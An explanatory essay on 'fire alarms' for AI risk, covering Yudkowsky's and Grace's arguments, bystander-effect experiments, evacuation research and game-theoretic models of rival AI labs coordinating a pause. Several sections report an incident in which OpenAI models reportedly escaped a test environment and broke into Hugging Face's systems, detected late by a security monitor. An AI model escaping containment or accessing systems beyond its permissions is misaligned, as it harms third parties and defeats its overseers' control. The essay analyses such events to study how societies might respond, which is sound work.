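# Fire alarms for AI risk: how societies could recognise a danger together

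## What is a "fire alarm" for AI risk?

In the debate over advanced AI, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that a danger warrants action now. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The comparison comes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that no event would let everyone know when to start working on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Many researchers thought it was too early to start and seemed to expect such an event later.

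Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, and Yudkowsky could not recall one evacuation for an alarm in which there had actually been a fire. Yet people who sit and glance at the smoke will get up and leave when the alarm rings. If doubt about the fire were holding them back, they should hesitate more at the alarm than at the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that they are worried about how they look to each other, since nobody wants to be the person who panicked over some steam. In a 1968 experiment, most students who were alone in a room filling with smoke reported it, but students in groups often stayed where they were. Once an alarm rings, each person knows that the others have heard it too, so leaving no longer looks foolish.

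Fire alarms may be somewhat better evidence of fire than the premise suggests. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), a long reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace suggests from memory that alarms wired to call the fire brigade may indicate a real fire at least 15% of the time. Even so, the strength of the evidence doesn't fully explain why people leave, because they also walk out for drills, when they know the chance of a fire is close to zero.

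Yudkowsky writes that a fire alarm produces "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". This definition doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, or even the alarm to be accurate. He also offers a test for readers who think AGI has an even chance of arriving within some number of years but feel too unsure to act on that estimate. The test is to imagine that everyone on Earth shares the estimate and agrees on the right response to it. If acting now then feels quite different, something other than uncertainty about the date was holding the reader back.

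Later writers have used the term more loosely. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* defines it as an event signaling that AGI may be imminent, and notes that some later uses leave out the social psychology. That omission matters, because an event that persuades one attentive reader is only a piece of evidence. Extending the term to any serious danger from AI is easier to justify, since a signal can serve the same purpose whether or not AGI is close.

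### The dangers, and why nobody can respond alone

Two dangers matter most here. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's control and against the developer's intent. The other is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to do harm on a huge scale, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues covers both. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report, published in February, found at most early signs in current systems of the behaviors that loss of control would require. In July, OpenAI's models escaped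 a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The analogy with a burning building fails in one important way, because a worker who leaves the building is safe whatever the others do, while an AI developer that stops alone is still exposed to whatever its rivals build and probably loses customers to them. Governments are in much the same position with one another. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that companies compete commercially and that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. One developer's precautions also can't cover everyone else's models. After the July incident, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as its own. Clem Delangue,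 the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Axios that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

So each party's willingness to hold back depends partly on whether it expects the others to hold back too. A signal that everyone receives together might therefore lead them to hold back when the same information, arriving piecemeal, would not.

### Warning shots, forecasts and monitors

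People often use "fire alarm" and "warning shot" as synonyms. A warning shot is best understood as a real event that causes limited harm and shows that greater harm is possible. The literature is inconsistent on this, as AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) acknowledges. The EA Forum's topic page reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* records a broader sense that would include an AI's escape attempt caught before it did any damage. The post *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* defines the term by people's reaction, requiring that the event change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. A commenter replied that by this standard COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for pandemics. Building the reaction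 into the definition also makes it impossible to ask whether a given warning shot had any effect.

The July incident is the obvious AI example. Booth reported in TIME that many people were calling it a warning shot (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). OpenAI adopted the term in August. The immediate consequences were limited, but the same behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm.

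The amount of harm a warning shot causes is a poor guide to whether it will set off an alarm. AI Impacts' catalogue of past cases includes the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The harm was too small to measure, yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. The accident was only part of the reason, since utilities had already cancelled many plants before it. COVID-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but AI Impacts finds that it led to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research and no significant change in policy. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists what an event needs besides harm. People have to blame AI for it and want less AI development afterwards, but the natural reaction to an AI-assisted cyberattack may be to buy AI-assisted defenses. Somebody also needs to have a workable policy ready.

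A forecast is a judgment about what is likely to happen. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led the group to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. Anyone who followed those benchmarks could have drawn the same conclusion, but they would have had no reason to think that legislators or rival companies had drawn it too.

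A technical monitor watches a system and alerts whoever runs it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on July 19 a security alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials on an internal service. By July 20 OpenAI's investigators had connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face, and on July 21 the company told the public. The monitor had worked, though late, but for two days almost nobody outside OpenAI could act on what it had detected. A monitor can trigger a fire alarm if someone has set up a way for its alerts to reach people outside the company.

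The best AI example of a fire alarm in the strict sense is hypothetical. AISafety.info describes an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in a world where people widely agreed that human-level general reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but there was no such agreement.

### Evidence, social permission and authority

A fire alarm can move people in three ways. To illustrate them, suppose a waste bin has caught fire in an office storeroom.

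An accountant is working with her door shut at the far end of the floor. The fire bell is her first sign of trouble, so for her it is evidence that changes how likely she thinks the danger is.

Six people in the meeting room beside the storeroom have been smelling smoke for several minutes but have carried on discussing the budget. When the alarm bell rings, they learn very little, but they gain social permission, which is the freedom to act on a danger without fear of looking foolish. Each of them can now stand up without in effect admitting to being frightened.

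A fire alarm can also work through authority: people take the signal as an instruction and face consequences for ignoring it. Suppose an office worker is certain that someone has burned the toast again, and has never much cared what his colleagues think. Neither evidence nor permission will make him leave. He leaves because a warden orders him out and the company disciplines people who stay.

A signal can easily serve one of these functions without the others. A text message from the detector to the building manager provides only evidence. A colleague who says she is fussy about smoke and is going outside gives the others permission to leave but tells them almost nothing new about the fire. A drill has only authority. In AI, a test showing that a model can escape its restrictions is evidence. A well-known scientist who admits to being worried gives permission, because less famous colleagues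 can then say the same with less risk to their reputations. A law that obliges a company to stop training a model has authority whatever the company's engineers believe.

Grace doubts that common knowledge explains much of what real alarms achieve, and gives a longer list, of nine ways a bell might get people out of a building. One way is by providing evidence of the fire to people who haven't noticed it, including those it wakes. Grace guesses that real alarms help mostly in this way.

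Four more make it socially acceptable to act. The first is common knowledge, which is the one Yudkowsky had in mind. The second is a sign that is hard to miss. Even without common knowledge, it makes others somewhat more likely to think you had a reason to move. The third is an impersonal instrument, which lets you act without relying on your own judgment, much as a hypochondriac might like to have a pulse oximeter to point to. The fourth is any motive unrelated to fear. If there is beer outside, or your frail mother insists on leaving at the first whiff of smoke, others can't tell from your leaving whether you are afraid.

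The remaining four belong mainly under authority, most clearly institutional rules. Grace places the pain of the noise close to these rules, because somebody installed the noise in advance so that even the least worried would want to leave. Someone who promised last week to leave if the bell rang has in a sense given himself an order, though the promise also protects him from looking scared. Norms could go under either heading, since leaving because it is what considerate people do is partly obedience and partly cover.

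Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about whether permission to worry can build up gradually. On Yudkowsky's account, it hardly helps unless it reaches everybody at once. Grace thinks it accumulates, so making a worry slightly more respectable to a few people is already progress, and the various ingredients never need to arrive together in a single dramatic event. A proposal that makes concern about AI a little less embarrassing therefore fails Yudkowsky's definition, but on Grace's view it may still be worth pursuing.

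### Alarms found and alarms built

Yudkowsky was looking for an advance in AI that everyone would see as the moment to act. This would be a found alarm, an event that everyone interprets the same way without having agreed on its meaning. A built alarm is a signal whose meaning people fixed in advance. Office fire alarms are built alarms, and Grace thinks the metaphor has obscured this. Grace doubts that anyone would run outside so fast if people had found fire alarms in nature, even if those alarms were just as sensitive to fire.

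Pure examples of found alarms are scarce. Even the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, which looks like one, came after scientists had spent years settling what such a hole would mean. AI Impacts lists the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals responsible, among the discovery's results. But Grace points to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that had already backed the theory of ozone depletion, and presumes that smaller groups of worried people had prompted it.

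For AI, that groundwork is in dispute. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers have an incentive to play down worrying results, even to themselves, so experts will never agree on what any single observation means. Grace argues that because almost every development worries some people and not others, a change in the social situation is more likely to produce common knowledge than a change in the technology. For example, Grace suggests that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go. Hawking had taken responsibility for judging the danger, and others could rely on his judgment.

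If people make alarms, the lack of one is partly a failure to make it. *Security Mindset, Fire Alarms and Trigger Signatures* grants that there may be no fire alarm for imminent AGI and asks what useful alarms could be built with present knowledge. Grace suggests choosing measurable benchmarks early, before anyone has a motive to explain them away, and getting respected bodies to agree on what each one means and what precautions should follow. People write such rules before the emergency, so a university dean who requires students to evacuate when the bell rings does not look frightened, and neither do the students who obey.

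Building a fire alarm also lets its designer turn a gradual trend into a yes-or-no signal. *The AI Safety community* cites experiments by Rachit Dubey in which people felt more urgency about a warming climate when they saw whether a lake had frozen each year than when they saw a temperature curve. The finding may be relevant to AI, whose capabilities also tend to arrive in small steps that people get used to, although people who feel urgency don't necessarily act on it.

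However, a built alarm is only as good as the threshold someone chose for it. Grace notes that a dormitory alarm is no better a guide than the residents' own judgment to whether burned toast warrants a fire engine. A threshold can also be too high. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but Booth reports that the duty applies only where an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy property worth over $1 billion. The Hugging Face intrusion triggered neither law, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

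## Why do groups fail to react to visible danger, and do real fire alarms help?

Yudkowsky's argument is based on an experiment by the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. In 1968 they had students at Columbia University fill in questionnaires in a small waiting room. After a few minutes they began feeding white smoke through a vent in the wall to see whether anyone would go and report it. They stopped after six minutes, when the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see.

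In Latané and Darley's experiment, half of the students who sat alone reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it, and 75% reported it by the end. Of the students who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, only 10% reported it. When three real students sat together, someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups. In the other five, all three students stayed in the smoke until the experimenters came in. If each student in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

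Grace finds the result with the actors unsurprising, because it is reasonable to defer a little to two people who seem to think everything is fine. But the groups of three were calm even though nobody had told them to be.

Afterwards, the students who had stayed put said they hadn't thought the smoke came from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and several thought it was smog the experimenters had brought in to imitate a city. Two of them, from different groups, believed it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and this did not bother them. Nearly all claimed to have paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

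Students in groups also took longer to notice the smoke. The median time was under five seconds for students alone and 20 seconds for the first person in a group. Latané and Darley suggested that people in a room with strangers politely avoid looking around in case they seem to stare.

### Why they stayed in their seats

If Yudkowsky is right that people are afraid of looking scared, each student glances at the others, who are pretending to be calm, and pretends too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not share it. Here the view would be that the building might be on fire.

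The students' own accounts don't fit this explanation well, because they denied ever having held that view. Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that students took other people's calm as evidence, so a student who saw two relaxed companions concluded that the smoke was harmless. Grace gives the students' testimony little weight, because someone who at some level wanted to avoid seeming frightened might well talk himself into believing the smoke was steam, and because the people in a filmed rerun of the experiment did not all look relaxed. That seems fair, but it also means that the interviews are little help in deciding between the two explanations.

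An earlier experiment by the same pair is more useful, because the bystanders in it could not see one another. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, seated each student in a separate room for a discussion over an intercom. One voice, a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Only the victim's microphone was on, so a listener could not find out what anyone else was doing. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four.

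Students in this experiment could not see one another, so neither explanation above can account for the fall from 85% to 31%. Darley and Latané attributed it to diffusion of responsibility. The duty to help, and the blame for not helping, are spread over everyone present, and each listener can suppose that somebody else has already gone for help. The students who did nothing were still concerned. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Embarrassment probably played some part, since Darley and Latané thought that students were afraid of making fools of themselves by overreacting. But students who thought they were the only listener had the same reason for that fear, and most of them went for help.

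Diffusion of responsibility is a worse explanation for why students in the waiting room didn't report the smoke. They could see that nobody else had gone to report it, and they were breathing it themselves.

The two experiments also differ in how the group as a whole did. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of acting by the end of the seizure, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, which is about the same as for a lone listener. The delay could still matter. By Darley and Latané's calculation, 45 seconds into the seizure a victim with one listener had about an even chance of having been helped, and a victim with five listeners had none. After that, the larger number of listeners made up for each one's hesitation. In the smoke-filled room it never did, and a group of three was only half as likely as a single student to raise the alarm. Seeing each other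 do nothing seems to make people even less likely to act. Both experiments were small, with eight groups of three in the smoke-filled room and 13 students in each of the one-listener and five-listener conditions of the seizure experiment, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

Grace suspects that fear plays no special role in why groups fail to react. People find it hard in much the same way to wear a cape in public, correct a professor's equation, or tell a large group on its way to a Japanese restaurant that everyone would prefer an Italian one. Grace expects that students would also find it hard to get up from their questionnaires if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. Grace uses a friend's word, "groupstruck", for anyone held back in any way by the presence of observers.

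One reason Grace suggests is that doing something different amounts to inviting the others to follow, which is humiliating if they don't. If people are instead afraid of looking scared, announcing that you are an unreasonably cautious person should make it harder to leave, whereas if the trouble is the implied invitation, the announcement should make it easier, because the others would know they needn't come. Grace intuitively expects it to be easier, but offers no experiment. The seizure study is as much of a problem for Grace's explanation as for Yudkowsky's, because none of the other students was watching.

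The seizure and smoke experiments produced less similar results than Grace suggests when she complains of needing two theories to explain them. Students who heard the seizure recognized an emergency ("My God, he's having a fit," many said to themselves) and then hesitated over what to do, while students who saw the smoke decided there was no emergency. The smoke experiment is the more worrying precedent for a danger that is hard to recognize.

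### When the danger is plain

Neither experiment involved any real danger, so it is hard to say that the groups were wrong. Perhaps, as Grace suggests, three people who all find some smoke unconvincing are justified in carrying on, while a person with only their own opinion to go on should check.

Later researchers looked at clearer emergencies. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants, in studies dating from the 1960s to 2010. People helped less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The reduction was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous, and Fischer and colleagues think this is because people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. It was also smaller when the other bystanders were real participants instead of actors told to do nothing.

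In an earlier experiment by Fischer, having company made people much less likely to help when helping looked less risky, but made little difference when it looked more dangerous. Participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman, as reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%.

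Research on real incidents supports this. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would do so by about 1.1, so a victim was more likely to get help in a larger crowd. The study counted a calming gesture as an intervention, as well as dragging an attacker away, and some of the conflicts were only animated disagreements. Most bystanders still did not intervene. An average scene had about 16 of them, and fewer than four did so.

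Mark Levine, a co-author of that study, argues in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025) that people are generally willing to help in serious emergencies, and that their success depends on how well they coordinate. He also reads the 2011 meta-analysis as showing that victims of dangerous emergencies are more likely to get help when more people are around. Fischer and colleagues make a weaker claim in their abstract, which is that danger shrinks the bystander effect and that in certain dangerous emergencies the presence of bystanders does not reduce helping.

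All this is good evidence against the popular belief that crowds stand by while people get hurt, but it is less reassuring about smoke. People can recognize a punch without looking to others for confirmation, whereas the students in the waiting room misjudged what they were looking at. The risks of advanced AI are much more like the smoke in this respect.

### Do bells empty buildings?

People often stay in their seats even when a fire alarm sounds, which is not what we would expect if doubt about the danger were what kept them there. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that Grace describes, a smoke alarm was sounding as well. A participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, but those sitting among actors stayed where they were. Dominic Abrams, the psychologist in the film, told Grace that the experiment was genuine, though the researchers never wrote it up. Abrams also recalled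 that they had tried it with three real participants, and that people were always slower when they had company.

Research on evacuation suggests that people often respond to fire alarms slowly or not at all. Proulx (1994), in *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, observed drills in four apartment buildings with about 100 apartments each. Residents took minutes to set out, and far longer in buildings where they could barely hear the alarm from inside their apartments. Other people hear the alarm but don't know what it means. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Evacuation* reports that 94% of occupants are unfamiliar with the international evacuation signal's sound pattern. It also reports that people in large buildings tend to ignore all kinds of alarms, mainly because so many are false.

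A columnist in NFPA Journal (2017), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, came across an extreme case at an airport. Alarms went off so often that the porters who push travelers in wheelchairs ignored them unless a radio call confirmed a real emergency. The columnist wondered what purpose the alarm system served and who would make all those calls.

These cases pose a problem for Yudkowsky's account of how alarms work. People who all know that the others have heard the bell may still not know that it is time to leave, or that the others think so. Grace adds that ignored alarms make later ones less effective, because people who have seen an alarm that nobody took seriously can't be sure that the next one makes it respectable to leave.

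Grace thinks that people respond much faster to a fire warden than to a bell. The evidence is a second film, in which people heard an alarm and waited for instructions, many of them growing more nervous. They left when a person in a vest told them to.

A better test comes from the Metro in Newcastle upon Tyne. Proulx and Sime (1991), in *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, ran five evacuations of an underground station. With only a bell, passengers took eight or nine minutes to start moving, and the exercise lasted nearly 15 minutes. When staff directed them, they set off within about three minutes and the station was clear in eight. With a brief loudspeaker message asking everyone to evacuate, the evacuation took more than ten minutes. It was fastest, at less than six minutes, when controllers used the loudspeakers to tell passengers what was wrong and where to go.

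So Grace is right that a warden is more effective than a bell, but the warden's authority may not be the main reason. Well-informed loudspeaker announcements worked slightly better than staff in person, and much better than announcements that gave only an order. People seem to move when someone who evidently knows the situation tells them something specific. The five evacuations each used a different method and different passengers, so they can't settle how much people were responding to evidence and how much to authority.

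Levine reports that footage of fires, earthquakes and attacks has shown panic to be extremely rare. Before this evidence, emergency planners had long assumed that frightened crowds behave irrationally, which is an argument for telling them as little as possible. Proulx and Sime questioned that approach in their conclusion, asking "Why Not Tell People The Truth?"

### The diners at Woolworths

The most famous story about people ignoring a fire alarm is about the May 1979 fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people in and around the restaurant. Grace quotes the evacuation expert Ed Galea, who says diners could see and smell the smoke and hear the alarms, but had paid for their meals and felt they had time to finish them. Grace thinks this is probably a real case of people staying put for social reasons, but has doubts about how well supported it is.

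The doubts are justified. *Fire at Woolworths Manchester, 8 May 1979* is Foster's account of investigating the fire for the store's insurers. The fire started among stacked furniture with foam upholstery and grew very quickly. Within about two minutes, the smoke reached two meters down from the ceiling across the whole floor, including the restaurant. People were already evacuating. Nine customers collapsed and died very close to a fire escape staircase, and an employee died nearby.

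According to the Woolworths Museum's online history, *Carelessness, complacency ... catastrophe*, which draws on the inquiries that followed, the alarm had not sounded in the staff areas, and because of a mix-up the staff had not called the fire brigade. The burning foam gave off cyanide gas, and people had less than a minute to reach safety. *Fire chief lashes slack laws after Woolworth’s tragedy* (The Press, 1979) reports that journalists who toured the building found half-empty cups, cutlery that diners had tossed down, and a woman's shoe on the stairs. This suggests that people fled rather than stayed to finish lunch.

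Some of the diners may well have lingered, and with so little time even a short hesitation could have been fatal. The Woolworths Museum also describes a 1973 fire at the Colchester Woolworths, which is a better example of reluctance. Some customers in the restaurant refused to leave even when they could see flames, and one elderly woman insisted on finishing the pot of tea she had paid for. Nobody was hurt, which may be why people remember the Manchester fire instead.

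### From minutes in a room to years of debate

The finding that applies most directly to AI is that people use each other's calm to interpret an ambiguous situation. An engineer who wonders whether a new model is dangerous can't see the size of the risk, but can see that the rest of the team is planning the next release. Surveys can partly check whether the others are calm or only look it. The meta-analysis is somewhat reassuring, since the bystander effect was weaker among people who were not strangers. But embarrassment may matter more to the engineer, who has to keep working with the team, than to a student in the waiting room, who never had to see the other two again.

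A debate that goes on for years also allows far more conversation than six minutes in a waiting room. In Grace's experience, people who notice something odd usually talk about it. One asks whether anybody else can smell something, another wonders if it is smoke, and a third gets up to look. Conversation can also reduce concern. Grace was once in a square in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a tremendous bang nearby. They remarked on it, joked about it and changed the subject, while Grace kept investigating by phone and tried not to let the others notice. But a worry that fades in one conversation can return in the next, and there will be many conversations over several years. The smoke experiment is therefore weak evidence that a society will never react. It is better evidence that a society will react slowly, and Grace suspects that the reaction to AI will be too slow.

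Another difference is that in a long debate, somebody has usually voiced concern already. Grace points to film of a classic conformity experiment in which an actor breaks with a group that is giving a plainly wrong answer. The real participant then gives the right answer too and becomes friendly with the actor. Similarly, once a few people have gone public with a worry, others can join them. But the worried and the unworried may then become rival camps, as Grace thinks happened with climate change and COVID-19, and people may feel embarrassed either to express a fear or not to, depending on their camp. AI has had prominent worriers for years, so a room of silent students no longer represents the debate very well, though it may still resemble many meetings inside companies and ministries. For those meetings, Grace suggests letting people discuss a concern in pairs or small groups before anyone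 has to raise it in front of everyone.

The role of fire warden is harder to transfer to AI. Passengers in Newcastle did as the staff said because the staff plainly knew the station, and because the passengers risked only a missed train if the staff were wrong. No one has that standing with AI developers in general, and a developer ordered to stop could lose its lead over its rivals. Grace proposes something more modest, which is that a company could appoint someone to oversee the safety analysis of its projects, with the power to order people to stop work on one. This job would still be harder than a real fire warden's, because a company that shelves a model may never find out whether it was dangerous, whereas people who leave a building usually learn the same day whether there was a fire. The company's staff would therefore have little evidence for deciding whether to trust the warden next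 time.

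## What is common knowledge, and when does collective action depend on it?

Knowledge is private when one person has it and mutual when everyone in a group has it, even if none of them knows that the others do. At the second level of mutual knowledge, everyone also knows that everyone knows. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge at every level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the teacher will be late but may think nobody else does. Once a student announces it to the room, it becomes common knowledge.

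An old puzzle shows that the higher levels of knowledge change what people do. Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have been eating barbecued ribs, and Cathy and Jennifer have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see the others' faces but not their own, so all three can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but at the second, Cathy and Jennifer both reach for a napkin.

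The cook had told them only what they could already see. But before the announcement, Cathy knew that her own face might be clean, and that if it was, Jennifer would see two clean faces and not know that anyone was messy. After the announcement, if Jennifer had seen two clean faces, she would have wiped her own at the first ring. She did not, so Cathy worked out that Jennifer could see a messy face, which had to be Cathy's. Jennifer reasoned about Cathy in the same way.

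In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann turned this sort of reasoning into a definition. We start from the real situation and step to any other that some member of the group cannot rule out. From there, we step to any that somebody could not rule out if that one were real, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation we can reach this way. Before the cook spoke, everybody knew that somebody was messy, but it was not common knowledge, because two steps led from the real dinner to one with three clean faces.

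Nobody can think through an endless series of levels, but the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that common knowledge doesn't require it. On his account, common knowledge can arise from a public event. Everyone knows that the event happened, anyone who knows this can tell that everyone else knows it too, and each person can infer some further fact from it. If people also know that they reason alike, all the higher levels follow, even if nobody spells them out.

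The airport porters all heard the same bell but did not infer that it was time to leave. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what a group treats as common knowledge may be false.

### Two companies that would both rather pause

Suppose two rival AI companies, Alder and Birch, have each found that the models they are building are dangerous. If both pause, each gains 1. A company that pauses alone loses customers and prevents nothing, for a payoff of −3. A company that carries on gets 0.

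| | Birch pauses | Birch carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 1 each | Alder −3, Birch 0 |
| **Alder carries on** | Alder 0, Birch −3 | 0 each |

Let *p* be the probability, in Alder's view, that Birch will pause. Pausing is then worth, on average, *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3 to Alder. This is at least as good as carrying on only if *p* is 75% or more. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) gives the general rule that, when the loss from pausing alone is *M*, each side must be at least *M*/(*M* + 1) sure that the other will pause.

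Alder's certainty about the danger does not settle the matter. If both companies are certain of it but each gives the other only a 60% chance of pausing, then pausing is worth −0.6 and both carry on. Nor can Alder simply look up the right value of *p*. Birch's choice depends on what Birch expects of Alder, so Alder has to consider what Birch thinks Alder will do, and then what Birch thinks Alder thinks. Grace gives a domestic version of the problem. If you privately put the risk of fire at 5%, but your friends might suppose that you put it at 0.01%, you may be less keen to leave than if all of you openly agreed on 1%. (Grace doubts that this explains much about real alarms.)

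Evidence of a worse danger can still help, because it raises what the companies would gain by pausing together. If pausing together were worth 9 instead of 1, a 25% chance that the other company would join in would be enough to justify pausing.

Common knowledge of the danger makes a joint pause possible but does not guarantee one. If each company expects the other to carry on, its own best choice is still to carry on, and both can continue indefinitely even though they agree about the risk. An alarm therefore has to change what the companies expect of each other as well as what they believe about AI.

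The 0 for a company that carries on while its rival pauses is probably too low, since that company might win the rival's customers. Call its gain *g*. Each company then needs a confidence of 3/(4 − *g*), which is about 86% when *g* is 0.5 and 100% when *g* is 1. If *g* is above 1, no level of confidence is enough, because each company would rather exploit a pause than join it. David Hume described this problem in 1740 with two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Whoever gets help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose part of the crop, even though both understand the situation. A fire alarm alone will not help rivals in this position, because they need an enforceable agreement.

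If a company that carries on alone would cause a disaster in which it also loses 3, the confidence it needs drops to 3/7, or about 43%. Morris and Shin show that when this figure is below one half, the two sides can almost always act together if the danger is likely enough, however badly they communicate. The chance of acting together therefore depends a good deal on whether the leaders of AI companies see winning the race as a prize or as a disaster for themselves too.

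### Why more confirmations can make things worse

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that if Alder and Birch have many levels of knowledge but not an endless series, they may do no better than if they had never communicated.

To see why, suppose that only Alder can tell whether the danger is real. Beforehand, the chance that it is real is 90%. If it is not real, any company that pauses loses 3. If it is real, Alder's computer emails Birch's, which confirms automatically. Alder's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing, as 1% of them do.

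If Birch receives nothing, either there is no danger (a 10% chance) or there is one and the email went missing (a 0.9% chance). The first is about eleven times as likely, so Birch carries on. Now suppose Alder sends the warning and hears nothing back. Either the warning or Birch's confirmation went missing. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, because Birch confirms only if the warning arrives. Alder is therefore less than 50% sure that Birch will pause, well short of 75%, and carries on.

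Birch can work this out. If Birch gets the warning and confirms it but hears nothing back, it thinks it slightly more likely than not that Alder never got the confirmation and will carry on. Birch therefore carries on too. The same argument applies however many messages get through, so neither company ever pauses.

Most people, including Rubinstein, find this result counterintuitive. Two friends whose computers had exchanged 17 confirmations would surely go ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some reasons why. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that people stop following long strings of messages if doing so takes any effort. Harvey Lederman points out that the argument assumes common knowledge that both players are perfectly rational. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will go ahead regardless, a few messages are sufficient. The email game predicts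 people's behaviour poorly, but it shows that the number of levels of mutual knowledge is a bad measure of how close a group is to common knowledge.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better approximation to common knowledge in 1989, called common *p*-belief. Something is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone does, and so on. Alder and Birch need common 75%-belief in the danger, but the chain of emails never produces even common 50%-belief.

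They would do much better with a single email and no confirmations. Alder sends the warning and pauses, 99% sure that it will arrive. Birch pauses on receiving it. When the danger is real, they pause together 99% of the time, and the plan would still work if nearly a quarter of emails went missing. The confirmations had made it harder to coordinate because each one that failed to arrive gave somebody a reason to doubt.

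So a single broadcast that nearly everyone expects nearly everyone to have heard may do more to help people act together than a long round of private briefings and acknowledgments. Lederman has also argued that strict common knowledge is never attainable, because no two people can be sure they perceive the same thing in the same way. Other philosophers disagree, but the dispute matters less to people designing an alarm, because they can aim for common *p*-belief instead.

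Morris and Shin also describe a case in which a warning always arrives, either at once or after a short delay, but the two sides have no shared clock. Each side wants to start only when the other has probably started, so each plans to wait slightly longer than the other, and neither ever begins. A warning that set a date for both to start would avoid this.

Common knowledge can also matter when people choose along a sliding scale. Suppose two friends want to meet on a long street, ideally at the bar at one end if it is dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One can see the weather, and the other has a forecast that is 99% accurate. Each allows for the small chance that the other has the wrong idea, so each shifts the dry-weather spot slightly toward the wet-weather one, then shifts it again to match the other's shift. This stops only when the dry-weather and wet-weather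 spots are the same, so the friends end up ignoring the weather, and would do so even with a better forecast. By analogy, rival companies would probably find it easier to coordinate on a plain pause than on slowing down in proportion to the danger.

### Watching who moves first

Alder and Birch have to choose without seeing what the other does. People who can watch one another may manage without common knowledge, because each can wait until enough others have acted. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called the number a person waits for that person's threshold. (This is a fact about a person, unlike the threshold at which an alarm sounds.)

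Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the second person to join, and the two of them are enough for the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person breaks the window and nobody follows. Granovetter suggested that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

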